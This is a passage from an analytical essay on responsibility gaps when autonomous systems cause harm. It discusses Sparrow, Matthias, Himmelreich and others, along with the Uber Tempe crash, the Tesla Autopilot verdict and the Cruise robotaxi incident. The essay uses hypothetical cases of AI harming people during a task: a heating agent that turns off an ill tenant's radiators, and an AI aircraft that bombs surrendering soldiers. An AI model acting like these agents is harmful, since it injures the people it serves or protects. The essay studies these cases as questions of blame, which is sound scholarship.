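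The presumption is strong because these people had shown the particular ability that failed. Calley knew the procedure for villagers in custody, and Alessandra had presumably looked after the dog for years. General intelligence would have been much weaker evidence, since a brilliant person may not know that a parked van heats up so fast. The ability to act matters as much as the ability to recognise what is wrong. Dursi refused to shoot, so refusing was possible. A private held at gunpoint might have recognised the crime just as clearly but had no real choice.

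Nobody can presume this much about the heating agent. It answered the tenant with good wishes, which in a human caretaker would be strong evidence that he had understood she was ill and could see what that meant for the boiler. In a language model, the polite reply and the decision about the heat may be largely unrelated, so the firm would have to test whether the agent had this ability by running it again on the same night's inputs.

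## Sparrow's autonomous weapon and the argument that nobody can be blamed

The judges in the My Lai case could blame Lieutenant Calley because he was an adult who could have recognised that killing captives was wrong. If a machine had killed the villagers, the judges would have had to look for a person to blame, and some philosophers think that in certain cases there would be nobody.

The best-known argument that nobody can be blamed comes from the philosopher Robert Sparrow. His paper *Killer Robots* (2007) imagines an uncrewed military aircraft, flown by an artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly signalled their wish to surrender. Sparrow stipulates that there was no targeting error and no confusion in the aircraft's orders. The machine knew the situation and had reasons for what it did. Perhaps it calculated that guarding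 prisoners would take too many resources, or meant to frighten other soldiers who were watching. None of its reasons justified the attack, and a human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge.

### Sparrow's five premises

Sparrow asks whom a court should try. His argument has five premises, and he leaves the last one unstated:

1. An army may use a weapon only if someone is normally responsible for the deaths it causes.
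2. The programmers are not responsible for what the aircraft chose to do, unless they were negligent.
3. The commanding officer is not responsible, because the officer did not control the choice.
4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish it.
5. There are no other candidates.

It follows that armies should not use such weapons.

The first premise rests on respect for the enemy. Sparrow thinks an army treats people "like vermin" if it kills them and nobody answers for it, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He also expects armies to behave worse if nobody can prosecute war crimes. He accepts that every war includes accidents for which nobody is responsible, but he objects to weapons that make this the usual result. He thinks anti-personnel mines have a similar fault.

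Sparrow gives two reasons why the programmers may not be to blame. They may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the army takes on that risk by using it. A weapon that learns from experience may also make choices that its programmers could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

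The officer who sends the weapon out seems a better candidate for blame, but Sparrow denies that the officer is responsible if the weapon really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence what it does without determining it. An army could still decide to punish the officer, but Sparrow thinks that would be unjust. He does hold the officer responsible for a weapon that is merely unpredictable, and he includes the autonomous weapons that existed in 2007. In that case the officer accepted the risk, just as an officer who orders an artillery barrage accepts the risk that shells will land off target.

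Sparrow holds that a machine, like any agent, can be responsible only if it is a proper target of punishment, and that punishment must make its target suffer. Docking a robot's wages, locking it up or destroying it would be punishment only if the robot suffered in a way that could move people to sympathy, and to remorse if it turned out to be innocent. Sparrow doubts that any machine will ever meet this standard. A machine that did would be a moral person, so armies would gain little by sending it to die in place of human soldiers.

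An army could require a human to approve every attack. Sparrow thinks this would avoid the problem for a while, but he expects armies to drop the requirement because machines react faster and an enemy can jam the radio link. Even with the requirement, approval may not mean much, because a fighter pilot who fires at an icon marked as hostile is relying on the software that marked it.

Sparrow compares intelligent weapons to child soldiers. Children can choose whom to shoot, so the adults who sent them do not fully control the killing, but children do not understand enough to deserve punishment for it. He writes that when child armies kill civilians, the deaths occur "without anyone being responsible". The comparison seems to work against him, because most people would blame the adults who armed the children, and blame them more because the children are too young to be responsible.

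Sparrow also shifts between two kinds of autonomy. He holds that if an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. That is doubtful even for adults, since if Captain Medina ordered the killings at My Lai, both he and Calley were to blame. It is much less plausible for a machine that, by Sparrow's own account, falls well short of an adult. In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2018), Michael Robillard makes a related objection, that it is incoherent to describe a weapon as making real decisions for which it is not responsible. He argues that either the weapon is a genuine agent and is itself responsible, or it carries out what people in an institution decided, and they are responsible. These may not be the only options, since young children make real decisions for which they are not fully responsible. But Sparrow still needs to explain why a half-formed agent should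 relieve the adults of any responsibility.

### Machines that learn

Three years before Sparrow, Andreas Matthias argued for a responsibility gap without assuming that machines make real choices. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias 2004) starts from ordinary machines. The operator is responsible for what a machine does as long as it works as the manufacturer specified, and otherwise the manufacturer is responsible. The operator knows from the manual what the machine will do, and this knowledge gives them control. Someone who burns down their house with a candle has only themselves to blame, unless the candle exploded, in which case the manufacturer is to blame.

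Matthias argues that learning machines upset this arrangement. One of his examples is a set of lifts that adjust to the traffic in an office tower. One day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lifts had changed their own settings since leaving the factory. The failure is also not a defect in the usual sense, because lifts that learn by trial and error have to make some errors to improve, and the engineer has to permit them.

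Matthias traces a gradual loss of control through the history of programming. In a conventional program, a programmer writes every line and can find any mistake. In a neural network, nobody can directly read what the system has learned, so engineers have to infer it from tests. If the network keeps learning while in use, the test results also go out of date. Matthias concludes that the programmer has become a "creator of software organisms" and that it would be unjust to hold people responsible for machines they could not sufficiently control. He thinks society will not give up these machines, so it has to find a way to deal with the gap in responsibility.

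Matthias's argument covers far more than Sparrow's, since it would apply to a heating system as easily as to a bomber, but it relies on a demanding idea of control. Matthias considers the reply that a manufacturer can know the statistics, for instance that 97% of lifts run close to their best possible performance. He dismisses it because a statistic does not guarantee that a given lift will make no errors. Yet people are routinely responsible for risks they know only as statistics. A surgeon who knows that an operation kills one patient in fifty has to answer for recommending it, although nobody can predict which patient will die. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts without adequate warnings. That concession is nearly enough for most of his critics, who place the fault in the decision to sell or use the machine.

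Many current agents also fit his description only partly. The developer finishes training the language model before an operator uses it, and after that only the text it reads and the notes it keeps change what it does. Nobody can read the model's dispositions line by line, but the developer can test them before release, and the results do not go out of date as they would for the lifts.

### What the commander controls

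The most careful reply about the commander is by Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*. In his version of the case, a commander orders a drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and it wrongly identifies surrendering soldiers as legitimate. He adopts a strict definition of control to avoid making things too easy for himself. A commander controls an outcome if there is an order for which two things are true:

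- If the commander gave the order, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations.
- If the commander did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

A commander who orders a reliable drone to bomb a certain compound at a certain time controls the bombing, even though the drone carries it out. If the commander instead orders it to patrol and choose targets, the commander does not control whether it bombs a particular column, because in a similar situation it might have chosen a different target or none. But the commander still controls whether people in the region face the risk of a wrongful attack, because there would be no such risk without the order.

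Himmelreich supports this with the example of a killer who has two victims and a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer does not control which victim dies but is obviously responsible. The killer means harm and the commander does not, so Himmelreich adds a second example, in which the leader of a mountain rescue team sends rangers out to save an injured climber, knowing that it is dangerous. The climber and a ranger die. The leader meant well and may not be to blame, but still has to explain the decision to the families.

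Himmelreich gives a good answer to the claim that commanders have no control, but he also concedes a fair amount to Sparrow. He holds the commander responsible for taking a risk with people's lives but not, strictly speaking, for the deaths of these particular soldiers. He also counts people as responsible if they owe an explanation and perhaps an apology, whereas Sparrow asks whom to blame and punish. A commander who took a reasonable risk after careful testing owes the families an explanation but does not deserve prison, so Sparrow could say that there is still nobody to blame.

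Himmelreich notes that other theories would make the commander responsible for the deaths themselves. One way to do this is by tracing, as in Porter's argument about delegation. The legal philosopher John Danaher writes in IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* that lawyers have long had doctrines for people who do harm by directing others, and that the debate over Sparrow's argument has mostly neglected these doctrines.

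### Whether careful people leave a gap

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, describes an engineer who builds an autonomous vehicle and sends it out without trying to anticipate what might go wrong. It injures some bystanders. The engineer could not have predicted exactly what it would do, but this does not excuse her, because she was negligent to send out an unpredictable machine without precautions. Königs concludes that a responsibility gap can arise only where nobody was careless or malicious.

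He then challenges people who believe in such gaps to name conduct that would be blameworthy if it led an ordinary machine to cause damage, but is blameless because the machine was autonomous. He thinks nobody has done so.

Perhaps no such conduct exists, but there can be a responsibility gap without it. Suppose a careful commander sends a well-trained human pilot, who murders the surrendering soldiers. The pilot is to blame, and the commander is not. If the commander instead sends an equally well-tested machine and it does the same thing, the commander is still blameless, and there is no pilot to blame. The machine's autonomy has not excused anyone, because the army has replaced the pilot with a machine that cannot be guilty. Himmelreich's definition of a responsibility gap requires that a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible. Königs objects that whether the human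 would be responsible depends on details that the definition leaves open. That is true in general, but Sparrow's description of the case supplies them.

Porter gives a more ordinary example, in which a good care home uses robots to help residents stand up. The makers developed the robots with physical therapists, and the robots adjust their speed and pressure to each resident. One day a resident, Tom, expresses his wishes in an unusual way while someone is mowing the lawn outside, and for no discernible reason the combination makes the robot wrench his shoulders. A human carer who pulled that hard out of impatience would be to blame, but in this case there may be nobody to blame. Porter would still trace the injury to the people who delegated the lifting, but would not necessarily blame them.

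Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller do not think such cases are a special problem. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci summarise their argument in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Society accepts that bridges and buildings sometimes collapse even when everyone took reasonable precautions, and on Simpson and Müller's view it can accept the same from AI systems if engineers have made failures as rare as feasible and kept the risk to each individual low. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci answer that this assumes what is in dispute, because engineers know what reasonable care involves for a bridge but not yet for AI. Their point was strong in 2021 but should weaken over time, because developers and operators who fail to guard against a type of failure can no longer call it unforeseeable once it is public knowledge.

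Tigard (2020) argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that technology creates no responsibility gap, because responsibility is a flexible practice that people can extend to new kinds of machines. People can change whom they hold responsible, but Sparrow was worried about fairness, and blaming careful commanders would not become fair just because everyone did it.

### What is missing when nobody is to blame

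Königs thinks that even if a few gaps are real, they do not matter much. Since gaps occur only when people have been careful, the threat of blame still deters the careless. An army can also obey the main rules of just war, such as sparing civilians, whether or not anyone is responsible for each death. He suggests that governments could express respect for the dead in other ways, such as monuments or a minute's silence, but this seems a poor substitute for the explanation that Sparrow says relatives deserve. Königs's better point is that the most respectful thing an army can do for civilians is to avoid killing them, which might favour autonomous weapons if they make fewer mistakes. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that it makes no sense to speak of a responsibility gap that troubles nobody, though this is mostly a point about how to use the word "gap".

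Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that Sparrow and Matthias discuss only one of at least four gaps:

- Culpability. Nobody is to blame for a harm, because nobody could reasonably have predicted or prevented it.
- Moral accountability. The people involved cannot explain what happened. A doctor who relies on diagnostic software may be unable to give a patient the reasons for her own diagnosis.
- Public accountability. Citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body, perhaps because a private contractor wrote the software that decides who receives benefits and will not reveal how it works.
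- Active responsibility. The people who design or use a system do not realise that preventing harm is part of their job, or are not able or motivated to do it.

These gaps can occur separately. The landlord who configured the heating agent was careless about frost and so can be blamed for the tenant's hypothermia. But if neither the landlord nor the firm can say why the agent wished the tenant well and then turned off her radiators, she still lacks an explanation. A gap in active responsibility may even be a reason to blame someone. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe an IT manager who sincerely believes that her products' effects on people's privacy and well-being are not her concern. She resembles FitzPatrick's Mr Potter, the businessman whose ignorance was his own fault.

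In 2016, Danaher described a "retribution gap", in which people want to see someone punished but there is no proper target. They may then pick a scapegoat or lose faith in the courts. Retribution gaps are probably much more common than gaps in blame because, as Königs notes, Danaher does not think that mere negligence deserves retribution. On that view, the landlord may be to blame and owe the tenant money, but would not deserve to suffer for it, even if people wanted that.

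In a later paper, *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. Some moral choices are tragic, he says, because every option wrongs or fails someone. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients might have to live with the choice for years, but nobody would have to if a machine made it. The argument is humane, but it applies only when each option is defensible. It is not defensible to bomb people who are surrendering, or to leave a woman with pneumonia in the cold to save some gas.

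Other philosophers propose that someone should take responsibility even though they are not at fault. Trystan Goetze argues that computing professionals have a duty to take vicarious responsibility for the systems they design. Similarly, parents whose child breaks a neighbour's window should go round and apologise, even if they did nothing wrong. Maximilian Kiener argues that people can make themselves answerable for harm that an AI system causes, either in advance or afterwards. Both proposals would give the victim somebody to talk to, which may be what she needs most. A careful person would not be guilty under either proposal. Kiener's also depends on someone volunteering, and people with a lot to explain may be especially reluctant to do so.

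### Blaming the machine

Sparrow's conclusion that it makes no sense to blame the machine needs a better argument than the one he gives. He requires a responsible agent to be capable of suffering, but many people blame companies, which do not feel pain. A company's shareholders and staff might, but people who blame an oil company for a spill are not necessarily blaming them.

In 2004, Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders proposed separating accountability from responsibility. They count a program as an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without being prompted, and can change the rules by which it does so. Such an agent can be the source of a moral wrong, and people can respond by modifying, disconnecting or deleting it. Floridi and Sanders call it accountable but not responsible, because a program can be an agent without intentions or other mental states. This usefully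 describes what engineers do after an accident, but deleting a faulty program is closer to repairing it than to blaming it, so the proposal does not identify the culprit that Sparrow was looking for.

Christian List develops the comparison with companies. He and Philip Pettit argue that some organised groups are agents in their own right and can be responsible for what they do. List thinks an AI system could in principle be responsible too, if it faced morally significant choices, could understand and judge them, and had control over what it did. The comparison shows that responsibility does not require a human body or brain, but current agents still lack much that companies have. The heating agent has no money to compensate a victim, and it is not made up of people who can recognise a wrong and feel ashamed of it.

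According to Robillard's summary, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser give two reasons for thinking that machines cannot make moral decisions properly: nobody can reduce moral reasoning to a set of rules, and a machine cannot act for the right reasons even when it does the right thing. The first reason is weaker against language models, which learn from examples instead of following written moral rules. The second is harder to dismiss, because if the heating agent had left the boiler on, it might have been because its training made that output likely, and not because the tenant mattered to it. The same may be true when it turns the boiler off. An agent that cannot act out of concern for people cannot show contempt for them either, and contempt or indifference is much of what people blame each other for. This seems a better reason than Sparrow's for exempting current machines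 from blame, although it depends on an account of what goes on inside them that nobody has fully established.

Floridi's recent work supports a similar conclusion. Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent* summarises a talk in which he argues that engineers have separated successful action from intelligence. AI systems solve problems and have serious effects without understanding or intending anything, so he would rather ask how to govern this new kind of agent than whether it really thinks. Giessler (2026), in *AI Agents & Autonomous Action*, also attributes to Floridi the worry that responsibility evaporates. The user intended the goal but not the harm, the operator configured the system but did not choose the act, and the developer built the system but did not build in this behaviour. Each one's share of responsibility is too small to have any effect.

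That description is misleading about blame, though it will often be accurate about how people feel. Blame is not a fixed amount that people divide among themselves. If the landlord and the firm were both careless, each is fully to blame for their own carelessness. Kiener therefore thinks AI often produces an abundance of responsible people. The difficulty arises when several people each contribute something too small or too reasonable to count as a fault.

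Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, is more open to holding machines responsible in a limited way. In practice, though, people might then stop looking for anyone else to blame. Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, point out that companies may have an incentive to persuade the public that their models are "agentic", because this can move blame away from the company. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, sees a similar risk in armies, where commanders might use machines as an excuse to give up their own responsibility for judgment.

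Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, agree that AI systems are not responsible for anything, since they lack moral understanding and cannot make amends. But they think it is a mistake to dismiss people who blame them. Their main example is a lawsuit from 2023, in which families of dead patients allege that the insurer UnitedHealth used an algorithm with a 90% error rate to deny care that doctors had approved. The company denies this and says that human reviewers made every decision. Killoran and Park suggest reading public blame of an AI system as information about what went wrong, and they describe three patterns:

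- People who say they do not understand how the system reached its result point to a lack of transparency.
- People who say that it ignored or overruled them point to a design that took authority away from humans.
- People who say that it should never have been allowed to do such a thing point to a breach of shared moral standards.

This is a sensible way to start an investigation. A tenant who complains that "the heating ignored me" is right that something failed, because her message had no effect on the boiler. But she cannot see whether the landlord's timetable or the firm's training caused the failure, so investigators still have to find out who was at fault.

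### When the weapon follows its configuration

In Sparrow's case nobody wanted the attack, and he assumes that the weapon was not supposed to behave as it did. Much of the argument's force comes from this. If the commander had configured the aircraft to take no prisoners, the crime would have been the commander's choice, and there would be no gap in responsibility.

The argument is also weak when the configuration is a fixed rule that leaves something out. Suppose the commander tells the aircraft to bomb any column on a certain road between five and seven in the morning. Enemy soldiers come down the road at six, unarmed and waving white flags, and the aircraft bombs them. The commander did not intend to kill people who were surrendering. But he controlled the bombing even on Himmelreich's strict definition, because his order would have produced it every time such a column appeared. Matthias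 would also hold the operator responsible, since the machine worked as specified. Soldiers do sometimes surrender, so the commander should have included an exception or kept someone watching. As with the landlord's timetable, the fixed rule is a reason to blame the person who set it. The main exception is when a developer sold the aircraft with a promise that it would recognise a surrender.

A configuration in plain language is harder to assess. Suppose the commander writes, "Keep the enemy away from the bridge. Use your judgment." A trained model interprets this, and the aircraft bombs the same unarmed soldiers on their way to the bridge. In one sense it did as it was told. But Matthias's rule depends on a specification that lets the operator predict what the machine will do, and no manual lists what a model will do with every sentence someone might type. It is therefore unclear whether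 the machine worked as specified, so the rule no longer settles whether the operator or the manufacturer is responsible.

The relevant knowledge is also split between them. The developer has tested the model but has never seen the commander's sentence, and the commander does not know how training has disposed the model to read it. Both might take reasonable care, and the harm might come from a combination of model and sentence that neither had reason to test. The argument for a gap then regains some of its force, although the gap no longer comes from a machine that makes free choices.

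How much force the argument regains depends on what the commander and the developer could have done. The commander knew that the instruction was vague and chose to give it to an aircraft carrying bombs. An officer who wants to leave room for judgment can still forbid attacks on people who are surrendering, require confirmation before the first strike, or test the instruction in a simulator that includes surrenders. Himmelreich suggests that people are expected to foresee more when the stakes are higher, which would make most of these precautions compulsory for a weapon. The developer can test how the model interprets vague orders and train it to ask for clarification when an order might permit something terrible. If both have done all this and the aircraft still bombs the soldiers, it is plausible that nobody is to blame for the first such attack, though this would be much less plausible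 for a second.

The landlord has fewer of these options than an army does. Someone who sets up a heating agent in an afternoon has no simulator and probably no idea that a model can send a tenant a sympathetic message and then fail to account for her illness in its next action. If the firm sells the agent to people like this and tells them that plain instructions are enough, it has taken on much of the work of finding out how its model will interpret those instructions.

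## Uber's test car in Arizona, 2018

Sparrow could stipulate that his aircraft made no targeting error, but after a real accident someone has to find out what the machine detected and why it acted as it did. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) did this in detail for the first collision in which an automated test car killed a pedestrian.

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. A Volvo SUV was approaching at about 44 mph, controlled by an experimental driving system that Uber had installed. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat in the driver's seat to monitor the system and take over in an emergency. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph and killed her.

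Uber was both the developer and the operator. It wrote the driving software, chose the route, set the limits on speed and braking, and hired the monitor. The argument over blame is therefore mainly between Uber and the monitor, its own employee, whereas in the heating case the landlord and the software firm could blame each other.

### The last 5.6 seconds

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet ahead. The road was dry and lit, and nothing blocked the view. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what happened next from the car's data.

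| Seconds before impact | Classification of Herzberg | What the software predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between standing still and driving along the left lane |
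| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the car planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, too late to steer around; a one-second delay began |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The delay ended; an alarm sounded and the car planned to slow gradually |

Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

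The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal typical of its class. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a lane would continue along that lane. It gave unknown objects no goal and predicted that they would stay where they were. Whenever the software changed an object's class, it discarded the object's earlier positions. Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time, but after each change of class the software treated her as a new object that had never moved.

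The braking rules came into play 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation where the car could avoid a collision only by braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or by changing its braking more abruptly than the system allowed. Its engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so they made the software wait one second after detecting an emergency, while it checked the hazard or the monitor took over. The software did not alert the monitor when this second began. After the delay, the car would brake as hard as permitted if that could still prevent a collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow down gradually. It would not brake hard just to make an unavoidable collision less severe.

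### What Uber designed and what the software got wrong

The car's sensors were working, but the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. That was an error of perception, since nobody at Uber wanted the software to mistake a woman with a bicycle for a car. The software followed its configuration when it discarded her earlier positions, waited a second and then slowed only gradually.

The failures of perception and judgment are hard to separate completely. The NTSB attributes the misclassification partly to a design that "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software never assigned the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian who was away from a crosswalk. If it had kept classifying Herzberg as a pedestrian, it could still have predicted from her speed and direction that she would cross, so correct perception might have saved her even under the old design.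 A better design could also have made the misclassification much less dangerous, because an object that keeps moving towards the car's lane is a reason to slow down, whatever it is. A human driver who could not make out the shape would probably have slowed down. Not acting on that movement was a failure of judgment that Uber had built into the configuration.

Experimental software is bound to misclassify things, so the NTSB concentrates on the safeguards around it. The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic braking. These switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise between commands from the two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo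 had an interest in that result, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, reproduced the crash on a closed course with a dummy and found that a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot.

Uber resumed testing nine months later with both systems switched on and using different frequencies. It had also removed the one-second delay and changed the software to keep the earlier positions of reclassified objects and allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. The company reported no increase in false alarms, but it was now testing at no more than 25 mph, so this does not show that the changes would have caused no increase at 45 mph. Uber could have tested at the lower speed from the start.

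### Who could have expected a pedestrian there

Uber taught its monitors to expect people crossing outside crosswalks. In the second week of training, they practised on a closed course with motorised dummies that stepped into the road. Vasquez and other monitors told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers on test drives, and Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. So the company had prepared its employees for a hazard that its software did not allow for. Even if the engineers didn't know what the trainers were teaching, they must have known that people jaywalk.

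The NTSB lists Herzberg's crossing as a contributing factor, and tests found enough methamphetamine in her blood to suggest that it had impaired her judgment. Arizona law requires pedestrians outside a crosswalk to give way to vehicles, nobody had recorded a pedestrian injury at the site in ten years, and four signs there prohibited crossing. But a city has little reason to put up such signs where nobody crosses, and the central reservation had brick paving that looked like a footpath, which the city replaced with rocks after the crash. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, called the crash "predictable and avoidable" and noted that more than 70% of pedestrian deaths happen between intersections.

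Uber could not have foreseen the exact sequence of classifications. This might excuse the company if blame required foresight that precise, as Zimmerman holds. On the looser standard, Uber would be to blame if it knew that its software made mistakes about objects and that some of those objects would be people crossing the road.

The danger was foreseeable to Vasquez too. She had completed the same training and driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode.

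### The charge against the monitor

Prosecutors declined to charge Uber as a corporation. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* reports that they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on 15 September 2020, and that Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family. No civil jury decided how much of the fault was the company's.

In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), the prosecutor said at the hearing that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. Her lawyer replied that Uber had put her in the car without a second employee, so a crash was "not a question of if but when".

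The evidence against her was strong. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Video from inside the car shows that she looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and did not look up until one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond in time.

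Her lawyers said the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she was looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone. The NTSB had concluded that she was looking at her personal phone. If the lawyers were right, Uber's messages had helped distract her, but she was still not watching the road.

The NTSB names Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system as the probable cause, and lists Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision as contributing factors. The agency does not assign fault, so this is not a ranking of blame. It found that Uber's test division had no safety department and no dedicated safety manager. Uber had cameras filming its operators but rarely checked the footage, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber's few checks found 18 operators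 breaking the ban on phones. The company dismissed nine and retrained the others.

During the same period, Uber went from two employees per car to one, partly to run more cars. The second employee had mainly recorded unusual events, but also watched the road, and their presence reminded the driver to pay attention. Psychologists have known for decades that people are bad at watching for rare failures and get worse as a system becomes more reliable, a problem usually called automation complacency. The NTSB found that Uber did not adequately recognise this risk, which suggests negligence rather than recklessness. But after catching 18 people with their phones, the company had little excuse for relying on each driver's self-discipline.

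### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, the human working with it can take the blame despite having had only limited control over it. This protects the reputation of the technology and its designers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Control room workers made the accident worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor. They thought there was too much water, because they had no gauge that directly measured the level in the reactor core. Early headlines blamed human error.

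Her other main example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to take over during a confusing emergency. One of them kept pulling the nose up when he should have lowered it. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but had not yet replaced the ones on this aircraft. American news reports focused on the pilots.

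Elish does not think this happens after every failure. In the 1980s, software errors caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give patients massive overdoses. The technicians could not have known about the malfunction, and by the time the story became public, investigators had found the manufacturer at fault.

Elish also discusses the Uber crash, though she wrote before prosecutors charged Vasquez. Within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the driver were possible. That fits Elish's description well, and so does the eventual criminal conviction of the employee but not the company. A robotaxi with an empty driver's seat, like the ones Cruise was running in San Francisco in 2023, has no driver to charge.

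But Elish's concept is about blame that falls on the wrong person, and Vasquez deserved some of hers. The workers at Three Mile Island and the pilots of Flight 447 were trying to solve a problem they did not understand. Vasquez had a clear view of the road and a working brake pedal, and she could have stopped the car without knowing anything about its software. Tracing also works much better for her than for Alessandra, who forgot her dog during a quarrel. Vasquez did not see Herzberg because she had chosen to look away, and she knew that Uber banned phones. Even Zimmerman and Rosen, who would excuse most careless people, could blame her if she also knew that looking away was wrong.

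Automation complacency explains why her attention would drift on an 11-mile loop she had driven dozens of times, but it is a much weaker excuse for watching television. If she had instead been staring at the road in a daze and had braked a second too late, most of the blame would have belonged to Uber for giving her a job that people predictably do badly. Elish's concept would then fit exactly, even though the prosecutor could still have said that she had one job.

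In the actual case, the concept is more useful for explaining how Uber escaped blame than for defending Vasquez.

### A jury that divided the fault

In a later American case, a court did weigh the faults of a distracted driver and a manufacturer together. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that helps with steering and speed but leaves the driver responsible. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt.

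In August 2025, the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists the damages against Tesla as $19.5 million for Benavides's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026).

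The jury heard evidence of public claims about Autopilot by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk. The claims were plainly relevant, though Tesla later argued that hearing them was unfair. A company that encourages drivers to trust a system too much has helped to cause their inattention, even if it also tells them to keep their hands on the wheel. Elish quotes Musk doing both in 2015, when he said Tesla's new steering software was "almost to the point where you can take your hands off" but that drivers had to keep them on.

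The verdict shows that a distracted human does not have to take all the blame. A criminal jury might still have acquitted Uber, because a civil jury divides damages on a lower standard of proof. But the case against Uber seems at least as strong as the case against Tesla. Tesla sold McGee a car, whereas Uber employed Vasquez, had already caught her colleagues on their phones and had a camera pointing at her.

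Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, and several groups filed briefs supporting it on 9 July. U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), which lists the appeal as pending, describes a brief in which business groups argue that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt non-standard safety features. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*).

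Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects that punitive damages are for wrongdoing and that the jury found the driver, McGee, primarily responsible. The foundation is right that Tesla should pay punitive damages only if its own conduct was bad enough to deserve punishment. But McGee's larger share of responsibility does not determine whether it was, because the jury's percentages only divide the compensatory damages.

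## Cruise's robotaxi in San Francisco, 2023

In the Uber and Tesla crashes, someone in the driver's seat could take part of the blame. The Cruise car driving through San Francisco on the night of 2 October 2023 had nobody inside it. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, wrote the driving software and ran the fleet, so it was both developer and operator. The car hit a pedestrian whom another driver's car had thrown into its path, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath it.

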